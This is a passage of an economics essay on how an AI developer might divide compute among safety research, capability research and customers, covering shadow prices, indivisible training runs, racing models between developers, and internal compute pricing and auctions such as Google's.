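Shadow prices come from the study of problems with many limits of this kind. Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan when each activity gives a constant return and draws on limited supplies. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, traces it to a booklet on planning production that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published in 1939. Kantorovich showed that the best plan has a number for each resource and product that measures what a little more of it would be worth. He first called these numbers "resolving multipliers" and later "objectively determined valuations".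 The booklet was unknown in the West for about two decades. During that time, Koopmans worked on transport problems of the same type, and George Dantzig rediscovered the general method while working on scheduling for the US Air Force. Dantzig also devised the simplex method, a practical procedure for computing the solutions.

A small linear example shows how the prices work when compute isn't the only thing in short supply. A developer has 100 units of compute and three kinds of work:

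- Safety projects are worth 5 per unit, and the researchers can run 20 units of them.
- Capability experiments are worth 3 per unit, and 60 units of them are ready.
- Customer requests are worth 2 per unit, and customers would use up to 40 units.

The best plan fills the most valuable work first, with 20 units for safety, 60 for capability and the remaining 20 for customers. Another unit of compute would go to customers, where it would be worth 2, so the shadow price of compute is 2. Enough extra researchers to run one more unit of safety projects would be worth 3, because the developer would gain 5 from the projects and lose 2 by taking a unit of compute from customers. This developer should focus more on hiring safety researchers than on buying chips for them.

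Koopmans lists the conditions that the prices in such a plan satisfy. At these prices, every activity in use makes zero profit, and no possible activity makes a positive profit. In the example, a unit of safety work is worth 5 and uses compute priced at 2 and researchers priced at 3, so its profit is zero. Any resource that the plan doesn't use up has a price of zero. If the developer had 130 units of compute, it could do all the available work with 10 units left over, so another unit would be worth nothing.

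### The missing market

Kantorovich wanted shadow prices because Soviet planners could not observe market prices for most of what they allocated. An AI developer dividing its chips between teams is in a similar position, although it can see the market price of compute.

Outside prices give some idea of what compute is worth to the developer. If a chip-hour were worth less to the developer than other companies would pay for it, the developer would do better to rent it out, where its contracts allow. If a chip-hour were worth more than the rental price, the developer would rent more chips until that stopped being true. But a developer short of capacity can value chip-hours above the usual rental price for many months, because nobody has enough spare chips to offer at that price.

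Anthropic's accounts suggest that this gap can be large. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving paying customers. Even if revenue grew only with the square root of serving compute, as in Gan's formula, the last dollar spent on that compute would bring in half the average, or more than three dollars. An hour of chip time is therefore probably worth more to the company than it costs.

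A developer therefore has reasonable evidence about the value of serving customers and somewhat weaker evidence about the value of capability research, which depends on later sales. It can also find market prices for everything safety research requires, including researchers, chips and outside firms to test its models. But nobody sells reductions in the probability of a catastrophe, so the developer has no market price for that result to compare with the revenue from a lost sale.

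Insurance sometimes fills this kind of gap, because premiums fall when risks fall, but it can't do so for the worst outcomes. No insurer could pay the claims after a catastrophe that wrecked the world economy, and the policyholders might not survive to make them.

Some decisions don't require a price for risk. If two safety projects need the same compute and one would reduce risk more, a developer should run that one first, whatever value it puts on safety. It should also reject any plan if another would give it both stronger models and lower risk. Kantorovich (1975), in *Mathematics in Economics*, similarly noted that planners who could not agree on a single goal could still look for a state that nobody could improve in every respect at once. This test rules out wasteful plans but leaves many acceptable ones, one for each value of b. In the square-root example, giving safety 5.9 units and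 giving it 20 units both pass.

### Three ways to value a reduction in risk

The most direct way to value safety research is to estimate the damage it prevents. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of world output, and a project would reduce its probability by one in a million. The expected damage avoided is $100 million, so if the compute could otherwise earn $20 million from customers, the project is well worth running. But if the project reduces the probability by only one in a hundred million, the expected benefit is $1 million and the developer should serve the customers instead. No existing experiment could measure the reduction precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

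This method works best for harms that have happened many times, such as fraud, where past losses show how often the harm occurs and what it costs. For a loss of human control over AI, both numbers are guesses. The damage estimate also depends on whose losses the developer counts, and a company may count few losses besides its own.

A second approach is to set a limit on risk and calculate how much must be given up to tighten it slightly. That amount is the multiplier on the limit. Gan's model instead finds the lowest risk for a given loss of customer services, but the exchange rate between the two can be used in either direction. Gan's scenario covers a takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. It starts from an assumed 75 percent probability of catastrophe during that period.

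In one of Gan's allocations, customers give up enough compute to raise safety research's share to 14.77 percent of the total, and the probability of catastrophe is about 58 percent. Moving one more percentage point of compute from customers to safety would reduce the services they receive during the period by about 1.3 percent and lower the probability of catastrophe by roughly 1.4 percentage points. At the margin, customers therefore give up about 0.9 percent of services for each percentage point of risk removed. These figures follow from the assumed risks and are not estimates of real ones.

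The multiplier measures how much in services must be given up to reduce risk further, which may be quite different from what the reduction is worth. It is also only as well-founded as the choice of limit. Still, even if decision-makers have no idea what b should be, they can say whether they would give up another 0.9 percent of services to remove another percentage point of risk. If they would, the limit is too loose, and they can tighten it and ask again using the new, higher multiplier.

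The third approach is to infer the value of safety from past choices. In the square-root example, a developer that gives safety 6 percent of its research compute, about Anthropic's reported share, acts as if b were 1.01. Giving safety a third, as Bengio and his co-authors proposed for R&D budgets, would imply a b of about 2.8. These numbers depend on the assumed curves and are valid only if the developer chose its share deliberately and got it right. A company that had always neglected safety would infer a low b from its own record and conclude that its current share was correct.

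Using the public's choices avoids that circularity. Governments value small risks to life partly by looking at the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. Suppose workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds one in 10,000 to their annual chance of dying. Ten thousand such workers receive $10 million for one expected death. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, reducing its probability by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths, worth $80 billion at that rate. The estimate based on a year of lost world output gave $100 million for the same reduction in risk, 800 times less.

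The larger figure gives weight to the loss of life, but it extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The pay workers accept for a small personal risk doesn't show what they would accept for a risk that everyone dies at once. They also have no say over the risks to people not yet born. A gap of this size is a good reason to distrust any single value of b. For catastrophic risks, tightening a limit step by step is probably the most useful of the three methods, because it presents the choice in terms people can judge instead of hiding it inside a damage estimate.

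### When both uses make the same product

Dividing compute is much easier when two uses contribute to the same result. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers how a developer should divide compute between training a model and running it. Within limits, one can substitute for the other. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, so that it needs less compute to run at the same quality, or train a model less thoroughly and use more compute on each answer.

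Epoch AI uses the rule of thumb that training a model with ten times as much compute can cut the compute needed for inference by a factor of ten. Under this rule, a developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each. Users would get answers of the same quality, and the total would fall from 101 units to 20.

A different exchange rate changes the best split. Suppose ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of a hundred. For small changes, 1 percent more training compute then saves about 2 percent of inference compute. With 150 units in each use, the developer could add 1.5 units to training and save 3 on inference, so it should keep shifting compute toward training. With 200 units for training and 100 for inference, 1 percent more training compute would use 2 units and save 2, so shifting further would not help. In general,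 if β factors of ten in training save α factors of ten in inference, training should get a share α/(α + β) of the total.

The rule of equal marginal values applies here too, but nobody has to decide what b is, because training and inference both go toward producing answers of a given quality and the developer only has to find the plan that uses the least compute. Epoch AI concludes that developers should use roughly similar amounts of compute for training and inference, unless the exchange rate between them is very lopsided or the known ways of trading one for the other run out. The analysis assumes that developers know demand in advance, and it doesn't cover the experiments that use most of a developer's research compute.

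Some choices within safety work have the same structure. A developer might want a monitoring model to catch 99 percent of attempts to misuse its product. It could train a better monitor or have a weaker one read each conversation several times. If both methods reach 99 percent, the developer can choose the one that uses less compute without putting a value on preventing misuse. It needs that value only to decide whether 99 percent is enough.

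### Training runs that cannot be divided

The rule assumes that a developer can move compute in small amounts. It can usually do this with experiments, but two-thirds of a large training run may not produce a usable model. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and could do either of two training runs, each needing 60. One run is worth 90 and the other 84. Safety work is worth 1 per unit in any amount.

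The developer doesn't have enough compute for both runs. The best plan is the 90-point run plus 40 units of safety work, for a total value of 130. The 84-point run with the same amount of safety work gives 124, and using all the compute for safety work gives 100.

Suppose the developer tries to reach this plan by setting one price per unit of compute and approving all work worth at least its cost.

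| Price per unit | Run worth 90 | Run worth 84 | Safety work | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Yes | Yes | Yes | 120 or more |
| Between 1 and 1.4 | Yes | Yes | No | 120 |
| Between 1.4 and 1.5 | Yes | No | No | 60 |
| Above 1.5 | No | No | No | 0 |

No price produces the best plan, because the price would have to be at least 1.4 to stop the 84-point run and at most 1 to let safety work go ahead. A manager who treated the runs as divisible would do worse still. They would calculate that the best use of 100 units is one full run and two-thirds of the other, at a shadow price of 1.4. Safety research would get nothing, and 40 units would go into a run that the developer could not finish.

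The value of extra compute also becomes uneven. With 101 units instead of 100, the developer would do one more unit of safety work and gain 1. With 120 units, it could carry out both runs for a total of 174. The 20 extra units would be worth 44, or 2.2 each instead of 1. Safety compute would fall from 40 units to zero even though the developer had more compute.

Economists have long known about this difficulty. Koopmans called increasing returns to scale the most conspicuous limitation of the models that shadow prices came from. Scarf (1994), in *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities*, explains that prices no longer guarantee the best outcome when production involves large indivisible projects. According to *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, any solution the multiplier method finds in these cases is still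 correct, but the method may not solve every problem. In the example, a price of 1.45 finds the best plan for a developer with 60 units and a price of 1.2 finds the best plan for one with 120, but no price finds the best plan for one with 100.

More complicated prices can help. *Integer programming and pricing revisited* (Williams, 1997) describes attempts going back to 1960 to find meaningful prices for problems with indivisible choices. Electricity markets face a similar problem with generators, which motivated *Efficient market-clearing prices in markets with nonconvexities* (2005). In the compute example, the developer could charge 1 per unit plus a fee of 27 for starting any training run. The 90-point run would come out ahead by 3, the 84-point run would lose 3, and safety work would break even and could take the remaining 40 units. But to choose the right fee, the developer would first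 have to work out that exactly one run should go ahead, and by then it would already know the best plan.

Safety research can be indivisible too. Suppose the developer whose capability research is worth 4√c could also run a safety experiment on a large model, which needs 30 units of compute and is worth 8 only when complete. With all 100 units in capability research, the total value is 40. Moving one unit to safety would lose about 0.2 and gain nothing, so a manager who considers only small changes would never start the experiment. Moving all 30 would raise the total to about 41.5.

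For these reasons, a developer should compare whole plans when deciding on a major training run or a very large safety experiment. A price per unit works better for the many smaller experiments that compete for the rest of the compute. A developer can also make a large run less disruptive by spreading it over more weeks, or by pausing it when customer demand is high, as Anthropic reportedly did at one Amazon installation.

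### Safety as a constraint

Many people would object to adding safety and capability together, because they want to prevent developers from trading safety against revenue. They think a developer should first make its models safe and then use the remaining compute as it likes.

If safety had absolute priority, it would receive every unit of compute that could reduce risk. In the square-root example, that means all 100 units, since another unit of safety research always helps a little. Hardly anyone wants that, so most people who favor absolute priority probably have a threshold in mind, such as a minimum amount of safety research or a maximum level of risk.

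A threshold also has a shadow price. Suppose a developer that cares only about capability must give at least 20 units to safety. It uses the other 80 for capability research, where the marginal value is 0.224, so lowering the minimum by one unit would add about 0.224 to the value of that research. The developer divides its compute the same way as one that faces no minimum and sets b at 2. A minimum of 50 units would give the same division as setting b at 4. Whoever chooses the threshold is judging how much capability to give up for safety, even if they never describe it as a trade-off.

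A shadow price of zero can also show that a threshold doesn't change the developer's decision. For example, a developer with b = 1 would choose 5.9 units for safety without any rule, so a minimum of 5 units would have a shadow price of zero. That minimum might still be useful later if the company's priorities changed.

A high shadow price does not by itself justify relaxing a threshold. The developer can measure lost sales precisely, while its estimate of the added risk may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Executives who reconsider the threshold each time compute is short will therefore hear precise arguments for relaxing it and vague ones for keeping it. A firm threshold spares safety teams from having to defend their compute during every shortage, which OpenAI's 20 percent pledge failed to do.

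A developer also has a moral reason to hold to a safety threshold. The developer bears most of what is lost by keeping it, but much of the harm from lowering it could fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A hospital that refuses to experiment on patients without their consent gives up some medical knowledge, but even a high estimate of that loss would not be a good reason to start. Similarly, the shadow price of a safety threshold measures what a developer gives up by keeping it, but does not establish whether the developer has the right to impose the risk.

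The shadow price is still worth calculating. If meeting a threshold has come to require a lot of compute, a developer can look for ways to achieve the same level of safety with less, such as hiring more researchers or sharing experiments with other companies. It can also consider the shadow price at a scheduled review of the threshold, when no team is waiting for the compute.

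## How competition changes what safety is worth to a developer

How much a developer values safety research depends on whose losses it counts. The private value is what the developer itself gains, such as fewer accidents to pay for and a better chance that the company survives. The social value also includes the harm the research prevents for everyone else.

The safety project described earlier makes a $100 trillion catastrophe less likely by one in a million, using compute that could earn $20 million from customers. Its social value is $100 million, so society gains if the developer runs it. But a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than its whole value, so the project is worth at most $1 million to its shareholders, who would do better if the compute served customers.

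In the square-root example, a developer that counts society's losses in full and sets the weight b at 2 gives safety 20 percent of its research compute. The share falls to 5.9 percent if it counts half of those losses and to 0.25 percent if it counts a tenth.

Competition can also raise the private value of capability research above its social value. If a developer takes a $1 billion contract from a rival by offering a slightly better model, it gains $1 billion in sales, but the customer gains only the difference in quality. In the square-root example, valuing capability at twice its social worth has the same effect on the division of compute as halving b.

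The argument that competition leads to too little safety compute has three premises:

1. A developer bears only part of the harm of a catastrophe.
2. Compute spent on safety makes a developer more likely to fall behind, which costs it revenue and influence.
3. A developer divides its compute according to its own gains and losses.

If all three are true, developers give safety less compute than would be best for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early formal model of this problem, published by Armstrong and co-authors in 2016. In the model, safety precautions slow a firm down, so each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting them, which pressures its competitors to do the same.

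### How much of the harm a developer bears

Some accidents cost the developer nearly as much as they cost society as a whole. If a coding model deletes a customer's database, the developer may have to pay damages and will probably lose the contract. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. But it argues that they neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks, and it cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Limited liability would produce this pattern, because a developer worth $1 trillion can pay for a $10 billion accident in full but for only 1 percent of a $100 trillion catastrophe.

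A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill a developer's executives and shareholders, so they have a selfish reason to avoid it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that pausing is in each developer's own interest if the risk is high enough.

A company that cares only about profit may keep racing even when the risk of disaster is very high. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can either race or keep pace with safety progress. Keeping pace carries no risk, while racing can cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both firms raced and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety. If the disaster rate is constant, the paper's formula implies that the firms earn more by racing together unless that rate is above 10 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, the chance of a disaster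 within ten years is 63 percent. Executives who also value their own lives should stop racing at a much lower disaster rate.

A developer that stops also doesn't escape the catastrophe if its rivals continue. Suppose three developers compete for a prize worth 100, each would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent if all three race. Each has a one-in-three chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so the expected payoff from racing is 0.7 × 33.3 − 0.3 × 200, or about −37. If one developer withdraws and the probability falls only to 28 percent, its expected payoff is −56. It should therefore keep racing, even though all three would be better off if nobody raced. Withdrawing would be better for it only if this lowered the probability below about 18 percent.

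The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a single developer's decision changes the total risk, and partly about how much the winner gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that even the threat of an existential catastrophe doesn't restrain developers when the winner gains a decisive advantage and the others get little. It suggests changing their incentives through private liability and sharing the winner's gains. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so liability for that outcome would have to cost the developer something in advance.

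### What falling behind costs

Safety research doesn't have to put a developer behind its competitors when it makes a product safer for the customer, because such products sell. A bank will pay more for a model that rarely invents figures, and much of the work behind such a model is hard to classify as either safety or product quality. But the bank has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to cause a global catastrophe, because a catastrophe would hit the bank whichever model it used, and the bank would struggle to tell which model was safer in this sense.

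Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion to the paper on allocating compute, estimates what a developer might lose by falling behind. In its model, three developers compete for a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's value. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one developer falls a month behind two rivals who are level with each other, its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which lowers its expected value by about 2.5 percent. Receiving its money a month later costs it another 0.25 percent.

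If all three developers delayed by a month, none would lose ground to the others, so each would lose only the 0.25 percent. The delay would also reduce the hazard at all three companies instead of one. A developer that delays alone loses eleven times as much and gets a third of the safety. Its loss per unit of safety is therefore 33 times as large, which makes it more reluctant to slow down than the industry would be if it decided jointly.

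Gan set the value of a lead at 1.08 to make racing developers put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, as the scenario assumes, and didn't measure it. The calculation still shows how the two motives interact. The probability of catastrophe is assumed to be 75 percent when developers race. It falls to 12 percent if speed no longer affects who wins the prize, and to 33 percent if developers still compete for the prize but count in full the hazard from their own research. Joint decisions lower it to 6 percent. Each motive alone adds much less risk than the two do together, so a policy that weakened either one could reduce the risk a lot.

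### The argument for staying in front

Some developers say they care about more than their own profits, but they may still want to race, because if they fall behind, a less careful company will lead. The leader has the strongest models to study and probably more say over industry standards and government policy. On this view, capability research at a careful developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe.

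Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful developer wins and 20 percent if its rival wins, and each is equally likely to win. The overall probability is then 15 percent. If the careful developer moved some compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe if it wins would fall to 8 percent, but it would also be less likely to win. The move would reduce the overall risk as long as the developer's chance of winning stayed above about 42 percent. A careful developer can therefore justify giving up some safety research to avoid a large loss of position, but it should accept a small loss to do more safety research.

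The effect of speeding up also depends on how the rival responds. If the careful developer speeds up and raises its chance of winning to 60 percent, the overall risk falls to 14 percent, provided nothing else changes. But if the rival responds by cutting its own safety work, and the risk if it wins rises from 20 to 23 percent, the overall risk is 15.2 percent, which is higher than if the careful developer had not sped up.

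Slowing down can also influence rivals. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a model by three economists in which competitors slow down if one company credibly commits to a safer pace. In Gan's scenario, when one of the three developers cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The assumed risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas it would fall to 6 percent if all three made the cut. A developer that believes these results has good reason to keep racing while campaigning for a rule that binds everyone.

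The argument also has the weakness that every developer can believe it is the careful one, and none can see this problem from its own position. Armstrong and co-authors call how much a firm minds a rival's victory compared with a disaster "enmity". A developer that considers its rivals reckless will mind their victory more and take more risks to prevent it. If every developer thinks this way, they will all cut safety to keep the others from winning. *Against Racing to AGI*, which is mainly about powerful nations, argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate their own benefits and neglect the alternatives.

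A lead over competitors reduces risk only if the developer eventually gives up some of it to do safety work. A developer that justifies capability training as a way to build such a lead should say in advance how many months of it they would give up, and for what safety work. Otherwise the developer can use the same argument every year to postpone the work.

### Racing developers that buy their compute

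A race may also lead developers to buy more compute in total. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that competition for a dominant position makes firms invest more than the social returns justify. A safety team could then get more chip-hours even if its share of compute shrinks. Whether this makes the models safer depends on how the developer uses the rest of the compute.

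Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this question with a model in which each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It uses X_p units to improve performance and X_s units for safety. Performance p and safety s are

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α / p^θ.

The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and A and B measure how productive each kind of work is. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. θ can be negative, for example if only safe self-driving cars perform well enough to sell.

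A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. In the main version of the model, each developer can independently cause a disaster, and s is the odds that it doesn't, so s = 9 means a 9/10 chance that it doesn't. The winner receives a prize of 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer loses d if somebody does.

In equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing its own purchases. Jensen and colleagues find the equilibria by computer, but their formulas also give the conditions that an equilibrium must satisfy. For two identical developers, with σ as the probability that neither causes a disaster, these are

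σ(½ + d)α / [(1 + s)X_s] = r

σβ[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)] / X_p = r.

This is the rule of equal marginal values again, with the market price of compute in place of the shadow price. In the safety condition, ½ + d is the value to one developer of avoiding a disaster, since it expects half the prize and would also avoid the loss d. The two developers together would gain twice as much, so each values its own safety work at half of what it is worth to both. Counting the public's losses would make the gap larger. In the performance condition, ¼ reflects the developer's better chance of winning. The two developers gain nothing jointly from this, because an increase in one's chance reduces the other's by the same amount.

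If compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles the amount it buys for both safety and performance, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). It rises if α is greater than θβ and falls if α is smaller. More expensive compute therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning extra performance compute creates danger faster than extra safety compute removes it.

Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, so that α/β is 1, and a disaster costs each developer half the value of the prize. Suppose also that B is 1 and A is such that the chance of avoiding disaster is 80 percent at a price of 0.1. The table shows how the equilibrium changes when the price doubles.

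| θ | Chance of no disaster after the price doubles | Safety's share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.9% | rises from 35% to 38% |
| 1 | 80% | stays the same |
| 1.5 | 81.1% | falls from 54% to 50% |

Doubling the price changes the risk by only about one or two percentage points, so the condition can determine whether risk rises or falls, but the effect is small. The safety share also moves in the opposite direction to safety, which makes it a misleading measure of whether the policy worked. With θ at 0.5, developers give safety a larger share of a much smaller total, and the outcome is more dangerous.

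Jensen and colleagues also consider a government or cloud company giving one developer cheaper compute. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as desired, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy may raise the chance of disaster by intensifying the race. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. If the favoured developer also profits from having a stronger model, it has a reason to keep improving performance even without serious rivals.

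When one developer is better at producing performance, whom to subsidise depends on θ. If θ is low, it is better to subsidise the weaker developer, because subsidising the leader can force the weaker one to cut corners on safety. If θ is high, it is better to subsidise the leader, because this eases some of the pressure on the developer most likely to win. At the highest values of θ in one example, the best policy is to subsidise nobody.

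Subsidising the developer that worries most about safety can backfire. When two developers differ only in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. That developer is more likely to cut back on safety under competitive pressure, which a subsidy reduces. The more worried developer gives up less safety when it falls behind. Subsidising the more worried developer is better, however, if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is very easy to achieve.

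These results come from testing many combinations of numbers, and Jensen and colleagues don't claim to have proved that they hold in general. They are stronger evidence that moderate subsidies can have surprising effects than they are evidence about which company should receive one.

### The firms' choice and the planner's

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, as the Harris School describes it, each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. In an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), the probability of catastrophe depends on how the winner divided its resources, according to the abstract. All firms suffer if a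 catastrophe happens, and otherwise the winner takes a prize.

In a simplified race with these features, firms divide their compute differently than a planner would. Suppose the firms share a fixed stock of compute equally. AGI would arrive after ten years on average if they used all of it for speed, and after twenty if they used half. The probability of catastrophe equals the percentage of its compute that the winner used for speed. The prize is worth 1, each firm loses 1 in a catastrophe, and the value of future gains and losses falls by 10 percent per year of delay. A planner for the industry chooses one division of compute for every firm to maximize their total expected gain.

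| Firms | Compute used for speed, firms choosing separately | Compute used for speed, industry planner | Expected gain per firm when choosing separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.101 |
| 2 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 0.026 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 11.8% | 0 |
| 4 | 25.3% | 9.5% | −0.013 |

As the number of firms grows, the planner puts less compute into speed because a catastrophe would hurt more firms, while the firms put in more because each counts only its own loss and a larger part of the danger comes from others. If the planner also counted public losses equal to 100 times the prize, it would put only about 0.5 percent of compute into speed. In this example, most of the gap between private and social value comes from harm to people outside the industry, and even a firm with no rivals would put far too much compute into speed.

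Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms increases both total speed and the probability of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms (three in the simplified race), they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

More resources always bring AGI sooner in the model, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. In the simplified race, doubling every firm's compute lowers the share used for speed from 24.3% to 23.9% with two firms, but raises it from 25.3% to 25.6% with four. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want to protect that gain, while firms that expect to lose from it mostly want to be the one that gets the prize.

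Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita describe how adding competitors can make a race either more or less dangerous. With more rivals, a firm's extra speed does less for its chance of winning, which weakens the incentive to race. But a firm suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, so a lower chance of winning also reduces the harm it can expect from being reckless. In their model, firms move faster than is socially optimal however many there are. The case for more safety compute is therefore stronger than the case for fewer developers.

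### What these models leave out

Both models make developers choose between safety and speed, so any compute a developer uses for safety sets it back in the race. A real developer can also take compute from serving customers and keep its capability research unchanged. It would lose revenue, and might later be able to afford fewer chips, but it wouldn't fall behind immediately. The premise that safety work puts a developer behind is weaker when the compute can come from serving customers, as Gan's single-developer model allows.

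Developers in the models also choose only once, so they can't learn from an experiment or react to a rival's progress. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time. They find that two self-interested firms can sometimes keep to a safe pace without regulation, because each knows the other will respond if it races ahead. This becomes harder if firms can hide their progress, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. But safety in their model advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms spend on it, so the model can't show how much compute safety research should get.

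The evidence is thinnest on how safety grows with compute. Jensen and colleagues assume that it follows a power law, as performance often does, but acknowledge that safety has been studied far less. They cite results on some safety benchmarks, including a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly as models get larger. The exponents matter for policy. If β is 0.5 and θ is 1, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely when α is 0.3 and more likely when α is 0.6. With performance unchanged, doubling safety compute would multiply safety by 1.23 at the lower α and by 1.52 at the higher one. A developer could look for such a difference by running the same safety project at several sizes, but it would also need to know how the project's results affect the odds of avoiding a disaster, which no existing benchmark measures.

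## Charging teams for compute inside the firm

A developer that has decided how much safety research is worth still has to get its teams to divide compute accordingly. One way is to charge them an internal price, which the company sets per unit of compute, in money or in tokens. This differs from a shadow price, which is a property of the best plan and exists whether or not anybody pays it.

The internal charge for compute can equal the shadow price. In the square-root example, a developer with 100 units of compute and a weight of 2 on safety should use 20 units for safety and 80 for capability research, and the shadow price is 0.224. If the developer charges both teams 0.224 per unit and rewards each for the value of its work minus the charge, the teams will choose 20 and 80 units on their own.

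But if the company rewards the safety team for only half the value of its work, perhaps because the results are harder to see, the team buys only 5 units at that price and 15 units go unused. If the company lowers the price until teams buy those 15 units, almost all of them go to capability research. The right price produces the best plan only if each team's rewards match what its work is worth to the company.

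### What to charge

Economists call a charge between two parts of the same company a transfer price. The standard rule comes from Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). As Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* summarises it, the best charge is the outside market price or, failing that, the supplying division's marginal cost. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) add that economists agree on the market price only where the outside market is competitive. In such a market, the company can buy or sell any amount at the going price, so that price is also its opportunity cost.

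A developer short of compute may need to charge its teams more than the usual rental price. Suppose it has 100 chip-hours, the usual rental price is $3 an hour, and nobody has spare chips to rent out. Its teams have 160 hours of work worth at least $3 an hour, but only 100 worth at least $8. If the developer charges $3, the teams ask for 160 hours, and someone has to choose among the requests and might approve a job worth $4 an hour while refusing one worth $20. If it charges $8, the teams ask for only 100 hours, and the most valuable work gets done.

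The marginal cost of running an installed chip for another hour may be only 50 cents of electricity, but charging teams that amount would increase the excess demand further. Hirshleifer's rule works here only if marginal cost includes the value of the work that the hour displaces, which is $8. In a month when chips stand idle and the developer can't rent them out, no work is displaced and the right charge is 50 cents. Charging the market price of $3 would then discourage useful work.

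Head office rarely knows enough about each team's work to calculate the right charge. An auction can find a price at which requests match supply. But a safety team, unlike a team that serves customers, has no sales to pay for compute, so the company has to give it something to bid with.

### Auctions for computer time

Ivan Sutherland described an early auction for computer time in *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968). Users bid for time on a PDP-1, which *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (2012) places at Harvard University, and the price rose and fell with demand. Each user was assigned an amount of money to bid with, and more important projects got more. Ygge and Akkermans report in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) that the users learned to bid properly over time. Monthly allowances of computer time can make use of the machine swing over the month, a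 common problem that the auction avoided.

Interest in such schemes soon faded. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, argue that the schemes were complex and brought little benefit when mostly cooperative users shared a machine under one owner. Four decades later, Google had a harder problem, with many teams competing for machines around the world. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009) describe the company's experimental auction in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*.

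Google gave its engineering teams "budget dollars", which they could use to buy, sell and trade processors, memory and disk space. Prices differed between clusters, which are groups of machines at one site. A team's bid listed one or more bundles of resources that would suit it equally well, and the most it would pay for any of them. The auction then ran in steps:

1. Each resource started at a reserve price, equal to its cost multiplied by a factor that was higher in crowded clusters.
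2. A program acting for each team requested the cheapest bundle on its list, or nothing if even that bundle exceeded the team's limit.
3. If teams requested more of a resource than was available, its price rose, and the programs chose again.
4. The auction stopped when no resource had excess demand. Every winner paid the same price per unit.

For example, a team might need 100 processors in either of two clusters and be willing to pay up to 500 budget dollars, or 5 per processor. If processors cost 4 dollars in one cluster and 3 in the other, the program requests the cheaper ones. It switches to the other cluster if the price of those processors rises above 4, and drops out once both prices exceed 5. The team gets either all 100 processors or none, which suits work that can't run on half the machines.

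Google ran six of these auctions over several months, with about 100 bidders and 100 resources. Most successful bids were for resources in underused clusters. Some large teams sold their space in crowded clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay. Stokely and colleagues interpret the premiums as a sign of what it would have cost those teams to rebuild their software for another site, which head office would have struggled to learn by asking. Bids also moved closer to market prices, with the median gap between a winning bid and the price paid falling from 0.9 percent to 0.09 percent in the last three auctions.

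These results show that teams respond to prices. But the auction stopped at the first prices that eliminated excess demand, and was not designed to find the most valuable division of the machines. Between 50 and 88 percent of the trades in those three auctions went through.

### Google's market for AI chips

Google has since built a much larger market for the chips it uses to train AI models. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) report in *Quota Marketplace* that this market allocates several hundred thousand chips across all of the company's business units. Before the market existed, administrators divided chips among units and teams every three or six months, after long negotiations. A team that needed more mid-quarter had to ask its administrator, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask executives, who often refused.

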